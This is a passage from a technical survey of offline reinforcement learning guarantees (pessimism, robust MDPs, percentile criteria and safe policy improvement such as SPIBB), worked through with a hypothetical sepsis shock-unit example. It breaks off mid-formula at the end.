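They also prove that, in the hardest problems, every method needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) once C* is well above 1. The two expressions differ by the square of the effective horizon, a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. When C* is almost exactly 1, the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N, as it does when a learner imitates an expert.

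*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a version of pessimistic value iteration needs only SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) records, which matches the paper's lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For problems with a fixed number of steps H and transition probabilities that may change from step to step, the number is H⁴SC*/ε². Both results hold with a slightly smaller coefficient in place of C*.

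One factor of the horizon comes from splitting the records. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a separate set of records for each backup, so that the values in the backup don't depend on the records used to estimate the probabilities, and the number of sets is proportional to the effective horizon. Li, Shi and colleagues use all the records in every backup and handle the dependence in the proof.

The other factor comes from a penalty that uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its full range. Under A, a patient is usually still in shock four hours later, so the value changes little from one decision to the next and its variance is 0.033. Over 6.7 decisions the variances add up to 0.22, which is the variance of a single outcome that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality must allow for a variance of 0.25 at every decision, or 1.7 in total, while Bernstein's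 inequality uses the actual variance. If the analyst knew that variance, the penalty for A would fall to about 0.02 and the lower bound would rise from 0.36 to 0.54.

Some earlier methods achieved the same rate for very accurate policies, but only above a minimum number of records, which for one method was on the order of SC*/(1 − γ)⁵. Li, Shi and colleagues remove this requirement, so their result also applies to small datasets, although it then guarantees only a large ε.

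The AI Clinician's model has 750 states. For a model of that size, with γ = 0.99, C* = 2 and ε equal to 10% of the largest possible value, the older rate gives a sample size of 150 billion decisions and the newer one gives 15 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sepsis data to which *POLAR* applies its method contain 48,795 decisions.

Even 15 million is close to the number of transition probabilities in such a model (750 × 750 × 25, or about 14 million). In general, far fewer records than probabilities can be enough. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasizes that pessimistic planning can succeed even when the estimated model is "completely off" as a whole. Pessimistic planning requires accurate averages along the courses that a good policy would produce, but not an accurate probability for every possible next state.

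### A good policy among those on record

The theorem compares the learned policy only with other policies that the records cover, so it does not establish that the policy is good in absolute terms. If every treatment in the records is ineffective, a near-optimal policy is also ineffective. The comparison also excludes any drug that the unit never used. In the shock unit, a policy under which only 7% of patients recovered would still be within the guaranteed distance of 0.60 from always-A.

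The pessimistic value is an absolute lower bound, since the true value exceeds it with high probability. For A, it is 0.36, while 67% of patients already recover under current care. A bound so far below current results gives a hospital no reason to change its practice. Some methods therefore fall back on current care where the records contain little data.

The penalty covers only sampling error, so it gives no protection if clinicians added B mainly for patients who were already improving. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so a policy can satisfy it and still do badly for a small group.

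### When there are too many states to count

A penalty based on counts requires several records for the same state and action. The sepsis model in *POLAR* describes a patient by 43 measurements. Splitting each into only "high" and "low" would produce 8.8 trillion states, nearly all with no patients. The analyst must instead fit a function that generalizes from some patients to similar ones, and assume that the chosen family of functions can do this correctly.

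Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the number of records needed to evaluate even one fixed policy can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This holds even if every policy's value is a weighted sum of known features and the records vary well in every direction of those features. Under these natural assumptions, ordinary regression would work for a single decision. With many decisions, the regression at each step has to extrapolate to next states that the records do not cover, and each extrapolation can magnify the error from the one before. If the error doubled at each step, it would grow about a millionfold over 20 decisions.

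Their construction covers the features well but not the states. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) instead assume bounded concentrability, the stronger kind of coverage, and a family of functions that contains the correct value function. Even then, some problems require a number of records that grows as a power of the number of states, a dependence that generalizing between states was supposed to remove.

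Both are worst-case results, and real clinical data may be easier. Theorems that give guarantees still need further assumptions. They usually assume that the family contains the result of every backup as well as the final value function, though some theorems instead assume a particular form for the transition probabilities.

The critical assumption in pessimism is that the penalty covers the error. When the penalty is based on counts, this follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With a linear model, the penalty is large for patients whose features differ from those on record, and it provably covers the error if the linear model is correct. No comparable proof exists for the neural networks used in practice. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same records and use the disagreement between their predictions as the penalty. But networks that share a design and training data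 can make the same mistake, especially for patients unlike any in the records. The penalty is then small where it should be largest, and the step L(π̂) ≤ V(π̂) no longer holds.

### Pessimism for treatment regimes: POLAR

*POLAR* extends the theory to policies that use a patient's whole history instead of only the current state. At each of K stages of care, the method predicts the next state from the history and the treatment. It subtracts a multiple of Γ from the reward, where Γ is a bound on the L1 distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. It then searches for the best policy in this penalized model.

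The central theorem has the same structure as the one for counts. Its main term is the sum of the penalties that the best policy in the chosen class would incur. A second term covers the error from stopping the search early and from approximating the policy. The main assumption is that, with high probability, Γ bounds the error for every possible history and treatment, including those absent from the records. *POLAR* gives formulas for Γ for linear models and for Gaussian processes (flexible regression models that also estimate the uncertainty in their predictions).

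In the linear case, the number of patients required grows as K⁴/ε², where K is the number of decisions, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. At that rate, going from 3 decisions (12 hours of care) to 18 (three days) would multiply the number of patients required by about 1,300. The Gaussian process needs more data. Its rate depends on how smooth the true relationship is, and if the relationship is not smooth enough, the bound does not shrink at all with more patients.

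In one set of simulations with three decisions and two treatments, the simulated clinicians chose the better treatment 95% of the time, so the alternative had few records. Every penalty gave better policies than no penalty, at every sample size from 50 to 20,000 patients. When the clinicians chose the better treatment only 55% of the time, small penalties or none worked best, and large ones made the policy too cautious. The differences faded as the number of patients grew.

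The test on real data used the first three treatment decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The reward was the negative of the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Across 200 random splits into training and test data, the estimated value was highest with a penalty weight of 20. Weights of 5 and 10 also gave higher values than no penalty, while a weight of 50 gave worse results.

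The theorem sets this weight at each stage to the sum of the largest possible rewards from that stage on. SOFA scores run up to 24, so if the rewards were unscaled, the theorem would require weights of 72, 48 and 24 at the three stages. The best weight in the experiment was below all of these. *POLAR* recommends choosing the weight by cross-validation, which is sensible for performance but leaves the resulting policy without the proven guarantee. The experiment's value estimates come from reweighting the recorded patients, not from treating new ones.

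### Keeping patients within the records

A penalty allows a policy to depart from the recorded data if the expected benefit is large enough. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how often the policy can do so. The method fits a boundary, called a guardian, around the recorded combinations of state and treatment, and searches only among policies that rarely cross it in the estimated model. Separate limits restrict how often oxygen saturation and urine output may fall below clinical thresholds.

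Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the boundary lies inside the region that the data support and a permitted policy stays there for H steps. They also prove that the policy satisfies the safety limits and comes close to the best safe policy. The proofs assume that probabilities vary smoothly and that the data are reasonably dense everywhere in the supported region, which they call a strong assumption.

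The bounds are much weaker than this summary suggests. One error term covers everything after step H and contains the factor γᴴ⁺¹/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, that term alone exceeds the largest possible value unless H is at least 459. With a decision every four hours, 459 steps take 76 days. The patient would have to stay within the supported region for that long, but the records cover at most 72 hours.

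Another term depends on the bandwidth, which determines how similar two patients must be for one's records to be used in predictions about the other. With 13 measurements and two treatment doses, halving the bandwidth multiplies the number of records needed for the same precision by 2²⁸, or about 270 million.

The theorem about the boundary also contains an error. It bounds the chance of failure by exp(−2N²g), where N is the number of records and g is the gap between two tolerances, but the proof supports only exp(−2Ng²). For g = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the stated formula requires 13 records and the proven one about 15,000.

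In experiments on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, Yan and colleagues replaced the guardian in the theorem with a simpler one based on similarity between patients. Their main policy had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under the clinicians, and a 51% higher reward. Without the guardian, the same method almost never agreed with the clinicians' decisions and earned about a tenth of their reward. This is good evidence that an unrestricted search exploits errors in the model. The mortality figures are much weaker evidence that the policy would reduce deaths, because no patient received the recommended treatment.

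When the guardian was added to conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, the average reward rose from 93 to 110. Estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9% to 5.5%, although repeated runs varied by nearly that much. A policy can earn more reward without saving more lives because the reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score. An improvement from 2 to 1 therefore adds 0.5, while an improvement from 12 to 11 in a gravely ill patient adds less than 0.01.

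### Pessimism with the wrong reward

Pessimism sometimes compensates for a badly chosen reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies on simulated robot tasks, many with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. On several datasets, the policies trained with these wrong rewards still performed well, and some did better than policies trained with the true reward.

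Their explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic method stays within the data at every later step, whatever the reward. On a task where a robot has to hop without falling, the recordings ended when it fell, so a policy could stay within the data for long only by keeping the robot upright, which was most of the task. Li, Misra and colleagues call this a positive data bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well by the wrong reward also does well by the true one. They prove that a pessimistic method can find a near-optimal policy if the records cover the best policy and either the reward is correct or the data have this bias.

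The effect disappeared on a running task in which every recording had the same length, and it was weaker on datasets that mixed good and bad behaviour. More varied records can therefore make a learner more dependent on the right reward, even though they let it find better policies.

A positive bias is plausible in medicine where clinicians consistently avoid dangerous treatments, because a policy that stays close to their practice will avoid them too. But the effect also depends on how the analyst records the end of a course. Suppose the shock unit's analyst set every reward to zero and treated death as an ordinary end with value 0. Always-A would then score −0.30, the sum of its penalties. A drug with as many records as A that killed half the patients every four hours, and cured none, would score −0.09, because its patients would incur fewer penalties before they died, so the algorithm would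 rank the lethal drug above A. When Li, Misra and colleagues tested wrong rewards on the hopping and walking tasks, they removed the transitions that ended a course.

They also warn that the data can be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. For benchmark tests, they recommend training each method with wrong rewards as well as the true one. If the wrong rewards give equally good results, the true reward contributes little to the method's success on that dataset.

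## What can be guaranteed against the worst plausible transition probabilities?

A pessimistic learner starts from one estimated model and lowers the score of actions with few records. In a robust Markov decision process, the analyst instead specifies an uncertainty set U of transition probabilities and judges each policy by its value under the worst member of the set:

V_U(π) = min V(π; P) over all P in U.

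The learner looks for the policy with the highest V_U. If the true probabilities lie in U, the policy's true value is at least V_U(π). The meaning of this guarantee depends on which probabilities the analyst put into U, and why.

### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing every policy under every model would take far too long in any realistic problem. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proves that value iteration still works if the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set of next-state probabilities, U(s, a), and any choice from one of these sets can occur together with any choice from the others. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed a similar approach independently. The best achievable worst-case values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

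V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) }.

The only difference from ordinary value iteration is the inner minimum, which theorists describe as the move of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the probabilities. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices elsewhere, so the search for the worst model splits into a small separate problem for each state-action pair. Iyengar also proves that every backup shrinks the gap between any two sets of values to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated backups converge to a single solution.

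The shape of the set determines how hard the inner minimum is to compute. Yang and colleagues describe the L1 set as the most widely studied, because linear programming can find the minimum over it. This set contains all probability distributions whose L1 distance from the estimate is at most ρ, the radius. Moving probability x from one next state to another uses up 2x of that distance, so the adversary can move ρ/2 in total. The most damaging move shifts this probability from the highest-value next state to the lowest-value one. If the highest-value state has less than ρ/2, the adversary takes the remainder from the second highest.

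In the shock unit, the best next state is recovery, with value 1, and the worst is death, with value 0. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves 0.05 of probability from recovery to death. Under the usual drug A, the four-hour probabilities become 0.05 for recovery and 0.10 for death, so always giving A has a worst-case value of 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. With drug B added, both probabilities become 0.10, and the worst-case value is 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. Starting from zero, the first three backups give values of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.24 for being in shock. The values converge to 0.50, and the learner recommends B.

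This calculation is similar to pessimism. If the best next state has probability at least ρ/2, the inner minimum equals the ordinary average minus (ρ/2)(max V − min V). Using an L1 set therefore amounts to subtracting a penalty proportional to the range of values across possible next states. The penalty reflects the number of records only if the radius ρ does.

### Sampling error and real change

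Using the same radius for both estimates assumes that the one from 20 decisions is as reliable as the one from 900. B has the higher worst-case value at every equal radius below 0.3, where both values reach 0. Its lead grows at first, from 0.08 with no uncertainty to 0.25 at a radius of 0.2, because courses under B are shorter, so the adversary's shift applies fewer times.

To cover sampling error, the radius has to be calculated from the counts. At 95% confidence, the Weissman inequality again gives distances of 0.103 for A and 0.69 for B. The worst-case value of always-A is 0.32. The worst-case value of always-B is 0, because the set includes models in which nobody given B recovers. The learner therefore recommends A.

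If the radii are computed from the counts, the true value of always-A in the unit that supplied the records is at least 0.32 with probability at least 95%. Because the learner chooses between two drugs, both uncertainty sets should contain the true transition probabilities simultaneously. A joint 95% guarantee needs a radius of 0.110 for A, which lowers the bound to 0.30. As records accumulate, the radius shrinks, and the bound rises towards 0.67 if the observed frequencies stay the same.

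A fixed radius of 0.1 instead describes how far the patients of another hospital, or of next year, may differ from those on record. The resulting guarantee is conditional and contains no probability: if the new transition probabilities are within 0.1 of the recorded unit's true ones, the policy achieves at least its worst-case value. More records do not shrink this radius. The figure of 0.50 for B also assumes that 20 decisions revealed the recorded unit's probabilities exactly.

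A hospital that adopts a policy learned elsewhere has to allow for both estimation error and differences between hospitals. If the estimate for A is within an L1 distance of 0.103 of the first unit's true probabilities, and the second hospital's probabilities are within 0.05 of those, then the second hospital's are within 0.153 of the estimate. Always-A then has a guaranteed value of only 0.16. The 0.05 allowance matters because it allows for a patient who would have recovered to die instead at one decision in 40, and patients on A face 6.7 decisions on average. Neither radius covers unrecorded reasons for adding B, which would need a separate uncertainty set.

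### The shape of the set

Iyengar's set contains every p whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p̂, Σ p log(p/p̂), is at most σ. For 95% confidence, σ is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. In the shock unit, σ is 0.0033 for A and 0.15 for B.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case value, always A | Worst-case value, always B |
|---|---|---|
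| None (estimates taken as true) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| L1, radius 0.1 for both drugs | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| L1, radius from the counts | 0.32 | 0 |
| KL, radius from the counts | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The bound for A is much higher with the KL set. In L1 distance, raising the chance of death from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as much as raising the chance of remaining in shock from 0.85 to 0.90. But 900 decisions are much better evidence against the first change, because a 0.10 chance of death would have produced about 90 deaths instead of 45. KL divergence accounts for this difference, so the KL set excludes models that the L1 set must include.

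The chi-squared formula is an approximation for large numbers of records and can fail completely with few. Suppose the 20 decisions with B had led to four recoveries, no deaths and 16 further periods of shock. Any model with a nonzero chance of death would then have infinite KL divergence, so the set excludes it. At σ = 0.15, every model in the set also has some chance of recovery, so every patient eventually recovers under all of them and the worst-case value is 1. Twenty decisions would thus give a nominal 95% guarantee that B saves everyone. If the true chance of death at each decision were 0.05, there would be no deaths in 20 decisions 36% of the time. The L1 set gives B a value of 0 on the same records.

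Analysts can also adapt the shape of the ambiguity set to the problem. In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik study sets that weight some next states more than others and choose the shape to raise the lower bound on the value.

### The worst in every state at once

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable, but it admits combinations of transition probabilities that could hardly occur together. If a patient has a 0.9 chance of surviving each day, the chance of surviving ten days is 0.35. A new strain of infection that could lower the daily chance to 0.8 on one unknown day would reduce this to 0.31. A rectangular set has to allow 0.8 on any day independently of the others, and therefore on all ten, which gives 0.11. A robust learner would therefore choose an alternative treatment with a known 0.20 chance of survival, although the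 chance under the original treatment never falls below 0.31.

The rectangular worst case also assumes that every estimate is too favourable at once, which sampling error is very unlikely to cause. If ten estimates come from separate groups of patients, and each has a 5% chance of being too favourable by some margin, the chance that all ten are is about one in ten trillion.

Linking the states would exclude such combinations, but the inner minimum would no longer split into separate problems, because the worst transition probabilities in one state would depend on those chosen in the others. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) derive their uncertainty set from the observed history and prove that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for general sets. No known algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size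 of the problem.

Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023) point out in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the uncertainty sets making the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. For example, a set could contain all models under which the records as a whole are reasonably likely. A model in this set that departs far from the estimate in one state has to stay close to it in the others. Li and colleagues propose an algorithm for these sets that improves a policy by gradient steps, without relying on the Bellman equation.

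A compromise is to use s-rectangular sets, which link the actions within each state but do not link the states. In the shock unit, suppose the adversary can move a total of 0.05 of probability, divided between A and B, and must choose the division before learning which drug the patient will receive. Always-A and always-B keep their worst-case values of 0.33 and 0.50. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each decision has a higher worst-case value, 0.10/0.175 = 0.57, because the average chance of recovery falls only from 0.125 to 0.10 however the adversary divides the 0.05.

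The best policy may therefore choose treatments at random, which clinicians may find hard to accept. Learning it may also take more data. Yang and colleagues derive sample sizes for L1 sets, assuming equally many simulated samples for every state-action pair, and s-rectangularity multiplies those sizes by the number of actions. These are upper bounds, so the true increase may be smaller.

The adversary in Iyengar's model can also pick different probabilities each time a patient returns to the same state, which seems like too much freedom if the probabilities are fixed but unknown. Iyengar proves that this freedom doesn't change the worst-case value of a policy that always acts the same way in a given state. It does matter for a policy that adapts, because clinicians could learn from earlier outcomes if the probabilities were fixed.

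Another way to restrain the adversary is to limit the change over a whole course of illness instead of at each step. Huang, Liang and Yang (2024) include this kind of limit in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, which studies processes where the next observation depends on the entire history. If two models of a complete course differ by at most 0.05 in total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, then survival differs by at most five percentage points, however long the course is. Huang and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded courses. The proof requires that a limited number of features predict the future and that the records cover the relevant histories.

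### Robust learning from partly covering records

Most early theory assumed that the analyst knew the uncertainty set exactly or had data on every state and action. Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, remove both assumptions. They seek a policy that does well under the worst transition probabilities within a KL divergence of σ from those that generated the records. Their only information about those probabilities comes from the records, which may omit some treatments entirely.

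Their algorithm combines the two kinds of protection. The uncertainty set, with its fixed σ, covers the change, and a penalty covers the sampling error:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in Û(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) − b(s, a),

with any negative result raised to 0. Here Û(s, a) is the KL set around the estimate. The inner minimum looks like a search over all k next-state probabilities, but Shi and Chi use an equivalent problem with a single unknown λ, namely the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of

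−λ log(Σ p̂(s′)e^(−V(s′)/λ)) − λσ.

The penalties from ordinary pessimism do not work here because the worst-case average is nonlinear in p̂. An ordinary average changes in proportion to an error in p̂, but a small error in the estimated probability of a rare outcome can change the worst-case average a great deal. Shi and Chi therefore use a penalty proportional to 1/(σ(1 − γ)√(p̂_min n)), ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, where p̂_min is the smallest positive estimated probability of any next state.

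They prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best possible once the number of recorded decisions is of the order of

SC_rob/(P_min(1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²).

S is again the number of states. C_rob is a concentrability coefficient that compares the records with the best robust policy under every model in the set. The records therefore have to cover the states this policy would reach both before and after the transition probabilities change. P_min is the smallest positive probability of any next state under the best robust policy.

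The theorem also requires at least on the order of 1/(d_min p_min) records, whatever the value of ε. Here d_min is the smallest share of the records that falls on any recorded state-action pair, and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability among those pairs. This minimum guards against the case where the records happen to contain no deaths. For the shock unit, it is 1/(0.0217 × 0.05) = 920 decisions before constants and logarithms. The unit has only 920 decisions on record, which is too few.

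Shi and Chi prove lower bounds on the number of records any method needs, for two ranges of σ. For σ up to (1 − γ)/20, the bound is of order SC_rob/((1 − γ)³ε²), which has the same form as the rate for ordinary offline learning. At γ = 0.99, with σ = 0.01 and P_min = 0.01, the rate for the robust algorithm is 100 million times that expression. Much of this difference probably comes from the proof, because the robust rate grows without limit as σ approaches 0, even though the robust problem turns into the ordinary one. They mention later work, for data from a simulator, in which the size of the uncertainty set no longer affects the number of samples needed once the set is small enough.

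For σ near log(1/P_min), the lower bound is SC_rob/(P_min(1 − γ)²σ²ε²). It differs from the algorithm's rate only by the square of the effective horizon, which is why the method is called near-optimal. However, the theorem's conditions imply that σ is at least 2.7 in this range. In the shock unit, a set with σ = 0.11 already includes a model in which nobody on A recovers. The lower bound and the algorithm's rate are therefore closest when the set is too large to give a hospital a useful guarantee.

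Shi and Chi tested the method on a gambling problem in which a player bets on coin flips until the balance reaches 50 or 0. The records came from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With few records, the method came closer to the best robust policy with its penalty than without it. They then tested policies on coins with different chances of heads. The best policy for the original coin won more often when the new coin was close to the original, but policies learned with σ = 0.01 or 0.2 won more often when the chance of heads fell below about 50%.

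### The percentile criterion

A set that covers every possible error in the transition probabilities gives more protection than an analyst needs if the only question is how good the policy is. The percentile criterion instead uses a lower bound on the policy's value. It combines a prior distribution with the records to get a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different transition probabilities P are. It then scores each policy π by the largest y for which V(π; P) ≥ y with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

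In the shock unit, if the prior treats all transition probabilities as equally plausible, the value of always-A has a beta distribution with parameters 91 and 46, one more than the numbers of recoveries and deaths. Its fifth percentile is 0.60. For always-B, the parameters are 4 and 2, and the fifth percentile is 0.34. The criterion recommends A, as the count-based sets do, but its bounds are much closer to the estimates. The 95% now refers to what is plausible given these records, not to repeated draws of records. It also depends on the prior, which in effect adds one recovery and one death to B's four completed courses.

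With many states, optimizing the percentile is non-convex and hard to solve. The usual substitute is a robust Markov decision process whose sets are Bayesian credible regions, which contain the true probabilities with a stated posterior probability. Lobo, Cousins and colleagues, in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline RL*, show that these regions can be needlessly large. A region has to allow for errors in every direction, including those that cancel out and leave the value unchanged, as when 6 recoveries, 2 deaths and 12 further periods of shock left B's value at 0.75.

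Lobo and colleagues instead compute, for each action, the posterior distribution of the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. They score each action by a low quantile of that distribution, its value-at-risk. In the shock unit, with one drug and the quantile at 5%, repeating this backup gives exactly 0.60 for A and 0.34 for B. In general, the method optimizes a lower bound on the percentile criterion.

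Lobo and colleagues compare the two approaches as the number of records grows. Any credible region with confidence 1 − α then extends outside the set implied by their method, even if that set is enlarged by a factor of nearly √(χ²)/z. χ² is the (1 − α) quantile of a chi-squared distribution with S degrees of freedom, and z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and α = 0.05, the factor is about 17. They use a much smaller α in their theorem to cover all 18,750 state-action pairs together, which reduces the factor to between six and seven.

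The value-at-risk method is still somewhat overcautious because it is equivalent to a rectangular set, which lets every state-action pair have its unfavourable quantile at once. Lobo and colleagues bound the resulting loss, relative to the best percentile value, by the effective horizon times the largest difference between an upper and a lower quantile. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

### A worst case among neural networks

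Counts and explicit posteriors are of little use when a patient's state consists of many continuous measurements. For such problems, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, propose solving a series of robust problems, each with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one. The penalty prevents abrupt policy changes during training.

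For a given uncertainty set, the worst-case value provably never falls from one round to the next. Staying with the previous policy would incur no penalty, so the new policy's worst-case value minus its penalty is at least the previous policy's worst-case value. Because the penalty cannot be negative, the same holds before it is subtracted. The backup within each round also provably converges. The claim that the sequence reaches the best robust policy has weaker support, because the proof relies on inferring that every action's value converges if the overall worst-case value does.

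These results take the set of plausible transition probabilities as given. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues train a group of neural networks on the same records and, at each backup, use the network whose prediction gives the lowest value. The true transition probabilities may not be among the networks' predictions, so the worst-case value is not a proven lower bound on the policy's true value.

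The experiments show good performance on D4RL, a standard collection of benchmark datasets. On 18 datasets from three simulated robots, the method scored an average of 89.1, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. The next best method, which optimises a percentile, scored 88.2. The new method did better on 11 of the 18 datasets, but its 16.5-point lead on one dataset accounts for the entire difference in the averages.

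Lin and colleagues also replaced the worst network with a randomly chosen one. Scores fell on every dataset, by 1% to 72%, and varied more between runs, so choosing the worst network helps on these tasks. But D4RL evaluates policies in the same simulated tasks that produced the data, so the scores are weak evidence about patients or conditions that have changed.

### Choosing the radius

For sampling error, the radius can be calculated from the number of records and the confidence level, using a concentration inequality. If the analyst instead chooses a smaller radius because it performs better in tests, the proven guarantee no longer applies, as with the penalty weight in *POLAR*.

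No formula exists for choosing σ to cover real changes in the transition probabilities. Shi and Chi treat σ as fixed in advance and leave its choice as an open problem. A single hospital's records can show how much its patients changed from year to year, but using that as a limit on future change is an assumption.

Records from several hospitals help if the counts are large enough. Suppose two hospitals had identical transition probabilities and each recorded 900 decisions with A. The L1 distance between their estimates would average about 0.03 from sampling error alone. With 20 decisions each for B, it would average about 0.25, more than twice the radius of 0.1 used above, and a real difference of 0.1 would be hard to detect. Even a precise comparison covers only the hospitals in it, and another hospital may differ by more.

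An analyst can report the guarantee at several radii instead of choosing one. If we treat the estimates for A as exact, the worst-case value of always-A is 0.67 at radius 0, 0.50 at 0.05, 0.33 at 0.1 and 0 at 0.2. Clinicians can then discuss, for example, whether their patients could be so much sicker that one decision in 40 ends in death instead of recovery. To answer, they need to know how the two hospitals differ in things like patient age, case mix and staffing, which the transition counts do not include.

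## Can the policy be guaranteed to do no worse than current care?

A worst-case value of 0.33 for always giving drug A does not tell a hospital whether to change its practice. Current care would also do badly under the transition probabilities that produce that figure. Safe policy improvement compares the two directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ must satisfy

V(π̂) ≥ V(β) − ζ,

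where the baseline β is current care and ζ is the permitted shortfall. "Safe" has a narrow meaning here. A policy under which a third of patients die counts as safe if a third die under current care.

### Errors that both policies share

An analyst can sometimes prove that a new policy does no worse than current care without knowing either policy's value well, because both face the same unknown probabilities. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an example in which the baseline makes a slightly poor choice in a well-understood state and then enters a second state worth either −10 or +10. A policy that corrects the first choice and is otherwise identical gains 1, whichever value the second state has. A test that compares this policy's worst value, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, would still reject it.

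The shock unit shows the same effect. At joint 95% confidence, where the L1 radius for added drug B is 0.740, the value of always-A could be as low as 0.30 and that of current care as high as 1, because the sets include models with no deaths. If the test compares one policy's lowest value with the other's highest, even current care fails against itself. But always-A differs from current care at only one decision in 46, and it is at most 0.06 worse when both are evaluated under the same model from the sets.

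Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline:

max over π of min over P in U of [V(π; P) − V(β; P)].

Maximizing the worst-case gain over current care, β, is the same as minimizing the worst-case regret against it. The maximum cannot be negative, because keeping β gives a gain of 0. If the uncertainty set U contains the true probabilities, the chosen policy is at least as good as current care, with no margin needed.

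It is NP-hard to find the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline, even for rectangular sets, and it is also NP-hard to compute the guaranteed gain of a single given policy. A change in the model that harms the new policy may harm the baseline more, so the worst-case model for one state depends on what both policies do in other states. As with s-rectangular sets, the best policy may choose treatments at random. For example, if treatment A gains 1 under the first of two possible models and nothing under the second, and treatment B does the reverse, only a random mixture of the two guarantees an expected gain.

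Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions as exactly known. This makes V(β; P) a constant, so an ordinary robust solver can solve the resulting problem. On a small grid problem, the method improved on the baseline even with few samples, where optimizing the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. Their baseline always took the same action in a given state, but the shock unit's clinicians use both drugs. The approximation would therefore treat both sets of estimates as exact and recommend B for everyone, as the naive learner does.

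### Copying current care where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) raises that objection and avoids the hard optimization by restricting the policies that the learner may consider. In its method, SPIBB, if an action has fewer records in a state than a set threshold, the new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the baseline does. The learner gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

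With a threshold of 50, B's 20 uses are too few for SPIBB to change how often B is given. The new policy must use B in 2.2% of decisions, as clinicians do, and A is the only option for the other 97.8%, so SPIBB returns current care unchanged. With a threshold of 10, 20 uses are enough, and the new policy gives B to everyone based on those same 20 decisions.

More treatments leave more room for improvement. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with four actions, two of which have too few records:

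| Action | Estimated value | Share under baseline | Enough records | Share under SPIBB | Share under relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The relaxed variant may choose a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It did better than the strict version in most of the reported tests, but it has no proven guarantee. The strict version's proof depends on copying the rare actions in their original proportions. The records show the outcomes of that mixture as a whole, so the analyst does not need to know each action's effect. Dropping one of these actions changes the mixture, and the expected outcome then depends on that action's poorly estimated effect.

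Laroche and colleagues repeated one experiment 100,000 times on a grid of 25 states. A naive learner, which optimized the estimated model, improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained them only once or twice. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except with low thresholds and very small datasets. A robust solver did worse than the naive learner because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

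### The threshold that the theorem requires

The thresholds in these experiments were mostly between 5 and 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 because it seemed the best compromise in tests. The theorem has its own requirement. For a threshold N∧, S states, A actions and values no larger than V_max, SPIBB's margin is

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) ln(2SA·2ˢ/δ)) − G,

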